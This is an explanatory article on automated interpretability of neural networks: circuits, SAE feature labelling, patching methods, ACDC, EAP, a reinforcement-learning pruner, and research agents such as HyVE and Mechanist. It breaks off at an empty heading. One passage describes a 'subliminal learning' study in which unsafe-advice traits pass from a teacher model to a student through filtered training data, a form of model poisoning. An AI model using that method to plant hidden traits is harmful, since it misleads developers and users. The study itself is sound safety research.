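# Automated discovery of generalisable interpretations of neural networks, and whether it can be trusted

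## Background: circuits, features and what it means for an interpretation to generalise

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down the algorithm those weights carry out. Researchers try to recover this algorithm, and at first they did so by hand, one network and one behaviour at a time. Automated interpretability uses software for parts of this work, including, more recently, language models that read experimental results, propose an explanation and sometimes choose the next experiment. The network under study is called the *subject model*.

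### The parts of a network

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Together, these lists are called the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a communication channel running through the whole model. Each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. Finally, the network turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. An *activation* is any number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces while processing an input.

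Two kinds of component carry out the computation in between. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how strongly to "attend" to that token and each earlier one, then brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer* processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of *neurons*, each of which adds up its inputs with learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total.

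Many neurons have no single meaning, which makes them awkward units to explain. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual hypothesis is that they result from superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap a little. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The overlaps do little harm as long as few properties occur at once. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input.

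To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites the subject model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many dictionary entries at once. The reconstruction loses some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The entries also depend heavily on the text used to train the SAE, which casts doubt on the idea that they are the subject model's own basic units.

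A *circuit* is a set of components, with the connections between them, said to carry out one task. The components can be heads, MLP layers, single neurons or SAE features.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model completes unfinished sentences with the indirect object, the person who receives something. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher by an average of 3.56 (the *logit difference*).

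One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that they say implement this procedure. The three main classes match the three steps. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the *name mover* heads pay to "John". The name mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output, so with "John" suppressed, they copy "Mary". GPT-2 small has three name mover heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head.

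The main tool for finding such heads is *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model, which go as follows for the example sentence.

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and save the output of every head. The model favours "Mary".
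2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One word has changed and the model now favours "John".
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head, say 9.9, with the value saved in step 1. The later layers recompute from there.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards "Mary", then repeat for each of the other 143 heads.

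If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that patching the head made no difference, and a value of 1 means that it completely restored the clean answer. If LD is 3 on the clean sentence, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, the value is 0.5, so the head accounts for half the effect.

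The choice of corrupted sentence limits what the experiment can find. A head that registers only that some person's name should come next has much the same activation in both sentences, so patching it has little effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that a positive result concerns the difference between the two prompts and doesn't support conclusions about other kinds of prompt. Redundancy can also hide how much a head contributes. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. Plain patching, one head at a time, can also miss heads. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers with it, while Wang and colleagues found all three with a refinement called path patching, which alters a head's output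 only along chosen routes, in this case the direct route to the logits.

### Locating, describing, testing

The work on the name movers involved three tasks, each of which can be automated separately. First, the researchers located the components, using path patching to identify 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the heads that most directly push the output towards the right name. Next, they described what these heads do. The heads give, on average, 0.59 of their attention to the correct name, so the researchers guessed that they copy whatever they attend to. Finally, they tested the guess. If the heads copy, more attention to a name should go with a stronger push towards that name in the output, and it did, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared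 with under 20% for an average head.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work in a similar way but add a first step, deciding what counts as a part. They note that the best-known programs for automatic circuit discovery locate components and leave people to describe them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) take a circuit's components as given and have a language-model agent work out what each one does. The descriptions can be wrong even when the list of components is correct, so success at one step is poor evidence of success at the next.

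An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the network computes. It is *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. "This head copies names" is plausible to anyone who has read the example sentence, but without the copying tests there would be no evidence that it is faithful.

Wang and colleagues also use "faithfulness" for a narrower thing, a score. They replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages and checked how much of the behaviour survived. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. That sounds convincing, but a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and without some heads that push against the right answer, came closer still, with a gap of 0.1. The full model does rely on the backup heads when the name movers fail, so the better-scoring circuit is the less complete account. (More generally,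 several mechanisms can fit the same evidence.)

### Four meanings of "generalise"

When researchers call an interpretation general they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the explanation holds on new inputs for the same task. Suppose we insert the short statement "Mary was happy" into the example sentence, just before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so the three-step procedure discards both and gives no answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit did even better than the whole model, with a logit difference of 2.7 against 2.1. They traced this to the way the circuit was tested. Disabling everything outside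 it leaves the second "John" as the only word that can reach the duplicate token heads, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time. Most heads kept their roles on the new sentences, and a new search for the circuit on these sentences found all the original heads plus some extra connections. The descriptions of the individual heads therefore mostly held, but the three-step procedure cannot fully explain the model's behaviour.

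Studies of subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") give mixed evidence on whether circuits generalise across sentence templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences built on different templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, and the groups had almost no connections in common. Yet *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit whose activations can be swapped between templates about as effectively as within one. The exception was the simplest template, whose activations did not work in the others. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues compared lists of important connections, while the other experiment fixed one set of components and measured how swapping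 their activations changed the output.

A stronger claim is that the explanation extends to related tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object task with one in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, 25 of 32 important heads (78%) were common to both circuits. This overlap is weak evidence on its own, because Li and Subramani found, across six tasks and five models, that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers overlap heavily even when the tasks are unrelated. With one discovery method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. However, most of the shared components in their study were MLP layers, while Merullo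 and colleagues counted only heads. Merullo and colleagues also found stronger evidence by intervening on the model. When they forced four heads to behave on the colour task as they do on the indirect-object task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

Third, a finding may *transfer* to other models, including those with a different size or architecture and those trained the same way with another *random seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Transfer is hard to define because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 9.9 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways components of two models might correspond: they might do the same job, appear at a similar point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with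 other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. The claim that GPT-2 medium also has name movers is of the first kind, which Trott treats as the minimum.

Finally, sometimes only the method carries over. Path patching runs on any transformer, and it may find a quite different circuit in each. That is useful, but being able to run a method on a new model doesn't make its answer there correct. Li and Subramani applied two automatic methods to the same five models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so in that experiment the circuit depended more on the choice of method than on the choice of task.

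In 2020, Olah and colleagues put forward three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The first two were that features are the basic units of a network and that weights connect them into circuits. The third, now known as the universality hypothesis, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several image networks of different design, but they called this evidence "anecdotal". They also pointed out that it could mislead, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies are different features but would respond to many of the same pictures. Later researchers have tested the hypothesis directly, with mixed results.

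Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up each new network's features in it. If universality were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

### Why automate

Analysis by hand is slow. Olah and colleagues report thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in one image classifier. Haklay and colleagues observe that a typical circuit analysis has taken several researchers a substantial amount of time, and researchers chose those tasks because they looked tractable.

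Even small language models have many components to explain. The models that Li and Subramani studied have two to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers. Counted by neuron, they have between 229,376 and 350,208 components. The SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million entries, and a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 130 working years to review them all. Unless findings transfer between models, researchers have to repeat this work for each new one.

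## Automatic labelling of neurons and automatic search for circuits

The older automated methods are of two kinds. Labelling programs describe neurons or SAE features one at a time, and circuit-search programs find the components and connections that carry out a task.

### Explain, simulate, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as GPT-2 small. Their procedure has three steps for each neuron.

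1. *Explain.* Run the subject model on a large collection of text and find the excerpts where the neuron's activation is highest. Show them to GPT-4, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. *Simulate.* Give GPT-4 the explanation and ten excerpts without their activations, and ask it to predict the activation at every token. Five of the ten contain top activations and five are random.
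3. *Score.* Correlate the predicted activations with the true ones.

GPT-4 is both the *explainer*, which writes the explanation, and the *scorer*, whose predictions determine the grade. If $a_i$ is the true activation at token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ the simulated one, and the bars mark averages over all tokens in the ten excerpts, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

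If a neuron's true activations on a single five-word text, "We met on Wednesday evening", are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 8, 4, the score is 0.875. Predictions of 0, 0, 0, 4, 2 would get the same score, because correlation depends on the pattern of the activations and not on their overall size.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, covers 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. Polysemantic neurons probably account for some of the low scores, since no short phrase covers everything such a neuron responds to. The team raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and having GPT-4 revise its explanation.

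### Labelling SAE features

SAE features are supposed to have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, so they became the usual thing to label. But there can be millions of them, and simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline that needs less compute. It records each feature's activations over 10 million tokens of text, then shows the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. Explaining a million features this way would cost about $200. One feature, active in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "circle back", received a label that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

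The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it wrote concise labels that missed many weaker activations. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more cases and scored better on average, though some were too broad to be informative.

Paulo and colleagues graded the labels with yes-or-no questions instead of simulation. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so they reasoned that a good label should above all show a reader where the feature is active. In *detection*, the scorer reads the label and an excerpt, then says whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the scorer says whether the feature is active on those tokens.

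A label can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, a feature might be active on "the" only in legal documents, while its label reads just "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the scorer will usually be right, since correct marks fall on "the" and incorrect ones mostly fall elsewhere. In detection, it will classify nearly every excerpt as activating the feature, because almost all of them contain "the".

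The usual grade for such answers is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's success rate on activating excerpts and its success rate on the others:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating items accepted}}{\text{all activating items}} + \frac{\text{non-activating items rejected}}{\text{all non-activating items}}\right)$$

Suppose a feature is active in eight of ten excerpts, and the scorer accepts six of the eight and rejects one of the other two. Its balanced accuracy is ½(6/8 + 1/2) = 0.625, and its plain accuracy is 7/10. A scorer that accepted every excerpt would have a higher plain accuracy, 8/10, but its balanced accuracy would be ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, no better than guessing. Such uneven sets are common. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, with 20 activating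 excerpts and five others. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses fuzzing with balanced accuracy to compare SAE designs on 400 randomly chosen features.

The new scores are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $676 with fuzzing and $588 with detection, against $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels against excerpts. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. This is evidence that the scores track a careful reader's judgement of a label, but it doesn't show that the label is faithful. High scores are possible even for SAEs trained on random networks and for rules that don't use the label.

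### Explained neurons that don't affect the answer

The first strong objection came soon after OpenAI's release. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the procedure at its best, on a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They first tested whether each neuron is active on all the words that fit its explanation, and on no others. Of the words that fit, 64% activated the neuron (the explanation's *precision*), and of the words that activated the neuron, 50% fit (its *recall*). A "days of the week" neuron, for example, was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence. Within this group, explanations with higher OpenAI scores did no better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

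Each score is based on five top excerpts and five random ones, which helps to explain this. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but only an excerpt containing "2001" would reveal the error. The top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

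In their second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons affect the model's answers. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year to later layers, replacing its activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places. For each concept, they swapped increasingly large shares of a layer's neurons, starting with those most confidently labelled with the concept, and compared the results with swapping the same number of random neurons.

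On most tasks, the explained neurons did about as well as the random ones, and only those for numbers did better. Neurons chosen because they were active on the relevant words and inactive on others did far better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. The swaps could therefore change the model's answers, but the explanations mostly identified the wrong neurons.

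This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the labels to edit a model or find where it stores a concept. It matters less if the labels are only meant to describe inputs, which is all OpenAI claimed for them. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label would be the same whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or counts sentences. The choice of unit also matters, because Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Even a perfect label for one neuron would therefore have failed their test.

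### Describing what a feature does to the output

Later researchers responded by describing features in terms of their effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. They proposed *intervention scoring*, which measures how much more easily a scorer model can predict a feature's label after reading text generated with that feature turned up. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so some features that seem uninterpretable may just have the wrong sort of label.

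Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to write such labels. The cheaper one, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction $v_f$ as if it were the final residual stream and converts it directly into a logit for every token:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts while holding the feature at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most. Unlike VocabProj, it includes what the later layers do with the feature.

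The text that activates a feature can differ from what the feature promotes in the output. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and it pushes the output towards the idea of war. Only the two facts together suggest that its role is to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels described both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five gave higher activations on average. For the output test, they generated one set of text with the feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets the label described. Across SAE features and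 neurons from four models, labels written from activating text did better on the input test, and output-centred labels did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests. When they compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, 41 pairs had much the same meaning and 13 had no clear relation.

The output-centred labels also helped find text that activates supposedly dead features, which had never been active in the usual datasets. Prompts built from the labels and their tokens activated 62% of a sample of dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

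This answers part of Huang and colleagues' objection, because the labels now include information about the output and the test involves an intervention. But the test is easier, with a one-in-three chance of passing by luck. It also forces the feature to a high value, so a label that passes describes what the feature can do when amplified, which may not be what it does on ordinary text. The methods also depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may fail on features that no set of tokens expresses, such as one that tracks position in a sentence.

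Automatic labelling still leaves people a good deal to do. They choose the units and the text, and decide what a vague label covers. Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just pizza ingredients. A label also doesn't show how earlier layers compute the feature, or how the feature works with others on a task.

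### ACDC

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers who find circuits by hand usually follow the same routine. They start by choosing a behaviour, with example sentences and a way to measure it, and then decide how finely to divide the network. Finally, they patch activations repeatedly to remove the parts of the network that the behaviour doesn't need. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the patching.

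ACDC works on *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. The residual stream connects each component to all later ones, so GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. In the greater-than task, for example, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should give endings of 18 or above a higher probability than lower ones. In the corrupted sentences, the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is correct. ACDC then proceeds as follows.

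1. Run the model on the corrupted sentences and save all the activations. Begin with every edge in the circuit.
2. Go to the output and choose one edge that leads into it. Replace what that edge carries with the corrupted value and run the clean sentences.
3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the full model. If the gap has grown by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
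4. Test the other edges into the output in the same way. Then move back through the network, component by component, until no edges remain to test.

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. If $P$ gives the full model's probability for each token $t$, and $Q$ the circuit's,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

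Suppose the threshold τ is 0.02 and the divergence so far is 0.10. The algorithm removes an edge if its removal raises the divergence to 0.11, but keeps an edge if its removal raises the divergence to 0.15. A larger τ therefore gives a smaller circuit. Each test builds on earlier removals, so the order in which edges are tested can matter, and Conmy and colleagues saw it change the result in one of their experiments.

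On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five of the circuit's component types. But the hand-found circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out nearly three-quarters of it. Some of the missing edges may not matter, because the 262 include every possible connection between certain groups of components.

ACDC's results also depend on its settings. For this result, Conmy and colleagues used the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years instead of the divergence. They also measured how well ACDC separates the hand-found edges from the rest over a range of thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.853 on this task with the divergence but only 0.461 with the probability difference. The published 68-edge circuit thus comes from a good threshold for a metric that scored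 poorly across the range.

Results on the indirect-object task were similar. One ACDC run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but it missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found some of those heads too, along with several that were not among the 26.

### Faster search with gradients

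ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching all the edges at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the task measure $L$ changes as each activation changes. For an edge that carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean sentence and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect is

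$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The estimated effect of an edge is the size of the change multiplied by the rate. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) give this estimate for every edge. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest effects, positive or negative.

The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant between the clean value and the corrupted one, but it often changes. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. Even so, EAP recovered the circuits humans had found better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They recommend using EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

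Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed one cause of bad estimates. If the gradient happens to be zero at the clean sentence, EAP gives the edge no importance, even when patching it would change the answer. Their version, EAP-IG ("integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. Five were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's did. Circuits from both methods overlapped heavily with the reference circuits, so measuring overlap alone would not have revealed the difference.

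### One search policy for many behaviours

All these methods start afresh for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single network, called a policy, to do the searching. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest for a behaviour. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge leaving one component, or stop. The reward depends on changes in

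$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $K$ is 3,000, and $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if its predictions match the full model's and 0 if they are no better than with every edge cut. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below a target τ (not the same quantity as ACDC's threshold), and $w$ and λ set the balance between the two.

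Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of only three tasks: indirect objects, greater-than and Python documentation. He then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours. For choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, it found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997. On a simple logic puzzle it kept 1,175 edges and reached only 0.826, but after 80 more rounds of training on that puzzle it reached 0.92 with 290 edges. Policies trained from scratch on each new behaviour, for more than twice as long, generally returned larger circuits, so the policy had learned something reusable about pruning from its earlier training.

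The policy is not yet a better way to find a circuit. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, with the number of model runs in brackets. Once EAP-IG has scored the edges, choosing among them takes no further runs. The policy was not originally trained on the last two behaviours, and it found their circuits after the extra rounds.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Khadka's policy |
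|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| "He" or "she" | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Simple logic puzzle | 108 (7,682) | not reached | 290 (2,446) |

The policy's run counts leave out about 600,000 runs for the original training and 40,000 for each set of extra rounds. EAP-IG also makes the policy's search much smaller by first discarding nine-tenths of the network. On the new behaviours, the policy's circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier researchers had named, including all seven for "he" or "she". However, the network has only 158 nodes, counting its input and output, so a circuit with 628 edges could easily include most of them.

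Here, only the method carries over to a new behaviour. The policy searches again and returns a new list of edges, which needs its own evidence. It doesn't predict that a mechanism from the indirect-object task will also appear in the pronoun task. Every experiment was on GPT-2 small, so the results don't show whether a circuit, or even the policy, would transfer to another model.

People still have work to do before and after a circuit search. Beforehand, they choose the behaviour, the clean and corrupted sentences, the measure and the threshold. If these choices are narrow, the circuit may be too. Conmy and colleagues' indirect-object experiments, for example, used 50 sentences from a single template. After the search, people have to describe what each component does and test the description, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

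## Research agents and models trained to read activations

Two newer families of methods use language models to do more of the explaining. A *research agent* is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it on the subject model, reads the result and decides what to try next. A *trained reader* is a language model trained to take a subject model's activations or weights as input and describe them in words, without running experiments.

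### Agents that test their own guesses

The first agents explained single units. MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes agents that investigated artificial functions built to resemble parts of a network. The agents could work out a function's general structure but were weaker on local details. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, 2024) explained individual features and neurons. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, then asked an agent to explain whole circuits, one component at a time.

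Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), starts from a circuit that someone has already located and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, without being told what the task is. One of the test networks is a two-layer transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE analyses the first MLP layer as follows.

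1. *Observe.* The agent writes a plan and some Python code, runs the code and summarises the result. Here, the layer's output has a different size at "x" than at other letters.
2. *Hypothesise.* It proposes that the layer is a yes-or-no detector for "x".
3. *Validate.* It designs an intervention and states in advance which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. If the layer does detect "x", giving "c" the activation that belongs to "x" should change the output to 1, 1, 2/3, as if the input were "x, x, a". The reverse swap should change it to 0, 0, 0.
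4. *Decide.* If the results support the hypothesis, the agent moves on to the next component. If they refute it, the agent goes back to step 2 with the refuted claim added to its prompt.

HyVE's agent gets at most three hypotheses for each component and five attempts to run its code in each stage. When it runs out, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so its report can contain descriptions that no experiment supports. At the end, the agent assigns each component one of five general roles, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and describes what the whole circuit does. With the best of four language models, the agent got 79% of the roles right.

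An intervention can test one part of a hypothesis and leave the rest untested. In a network that flags spam words, an MLP layer checks each word separately, but one agent guessed that the layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The agent planned to patch the layer at the spam words, disable one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the layer matters, but not that it combines information.

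Khan and colleagues also gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing the loop. It intervened on the network in only 15 tasks, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the other four from the examples without loading the network. Even so, it described the task correctly as often as HyVE did. A correct description of the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has looked inside the network.

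### Mechanist

HyVE depends on people to choose a behaviour and find its circuit. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from only a research topic. A coordinating program calls four agents in turn.

1. The *hypothesis agent* asks whether some behaviour exists, what mechanism produces it, or what use the mechanism might have. It searches a knowledge graph of 13,000 studies on AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields.
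2. The *experiment agent* turns the hypothesis into code. It picks the data, models and measures, draws on a library of 32 methods for analysing networks, intervening on them and validating the results, and runs a quick check before the full experiment.
3. The *verification agent* checks that the data and measures are sound and that every reported result comes from an experiment that finished. If the results support the hypothesis, it tests whether they hold up under a change of method, dataset or model.
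4. The *iteration agent* takes findings that fail these checks. It sends either the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision, until the conclusion holds or the budget runs out.

The retest makes this design more careful than HyVE's, although a result that holds on a different dataset may still not transfer to another model. The checks are also not fully independent, because Claude Opus 4.7 powered all four agents in the published case studies and so both proposed and verified each hypothesis. A different model, GPT-5.4, reviews the work only in the iteration stage, which a finding skips if it passes verification the first time.

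One of Mechanist's best case studies built on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mention it. Mechanist fine-tuned a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, collected its answers to safety questions and discarded those that a filter judged unsafe. It then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the remaining answers. On laboratory questions with pictures, the student gave unsafe answers 48.6% of the time, against 20.3% for the original model. A student trained in the same way on safe answers from an ordinary teacher gave unsafe answers 18.3% of the time, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show which parts of the network carry the trait. Another case study, on attention heads that handle beliefs, proposes a mechanism.

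To measure how reliably Mechanist runs experiments, Wang, Fang and colleagues had it reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 graded the results separately. Mechanist was more reliable than Claude Code and AI-Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Reproducing papers is a reasonable test of whether an agent can carry out an experiment, because its results can be compared with the published ones. It gives less reason to trust the agent's new hypotheses. Those were graded for novelty, impact and testability, and a hypothesis can do well on all three and still be false.

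### Activation oracles

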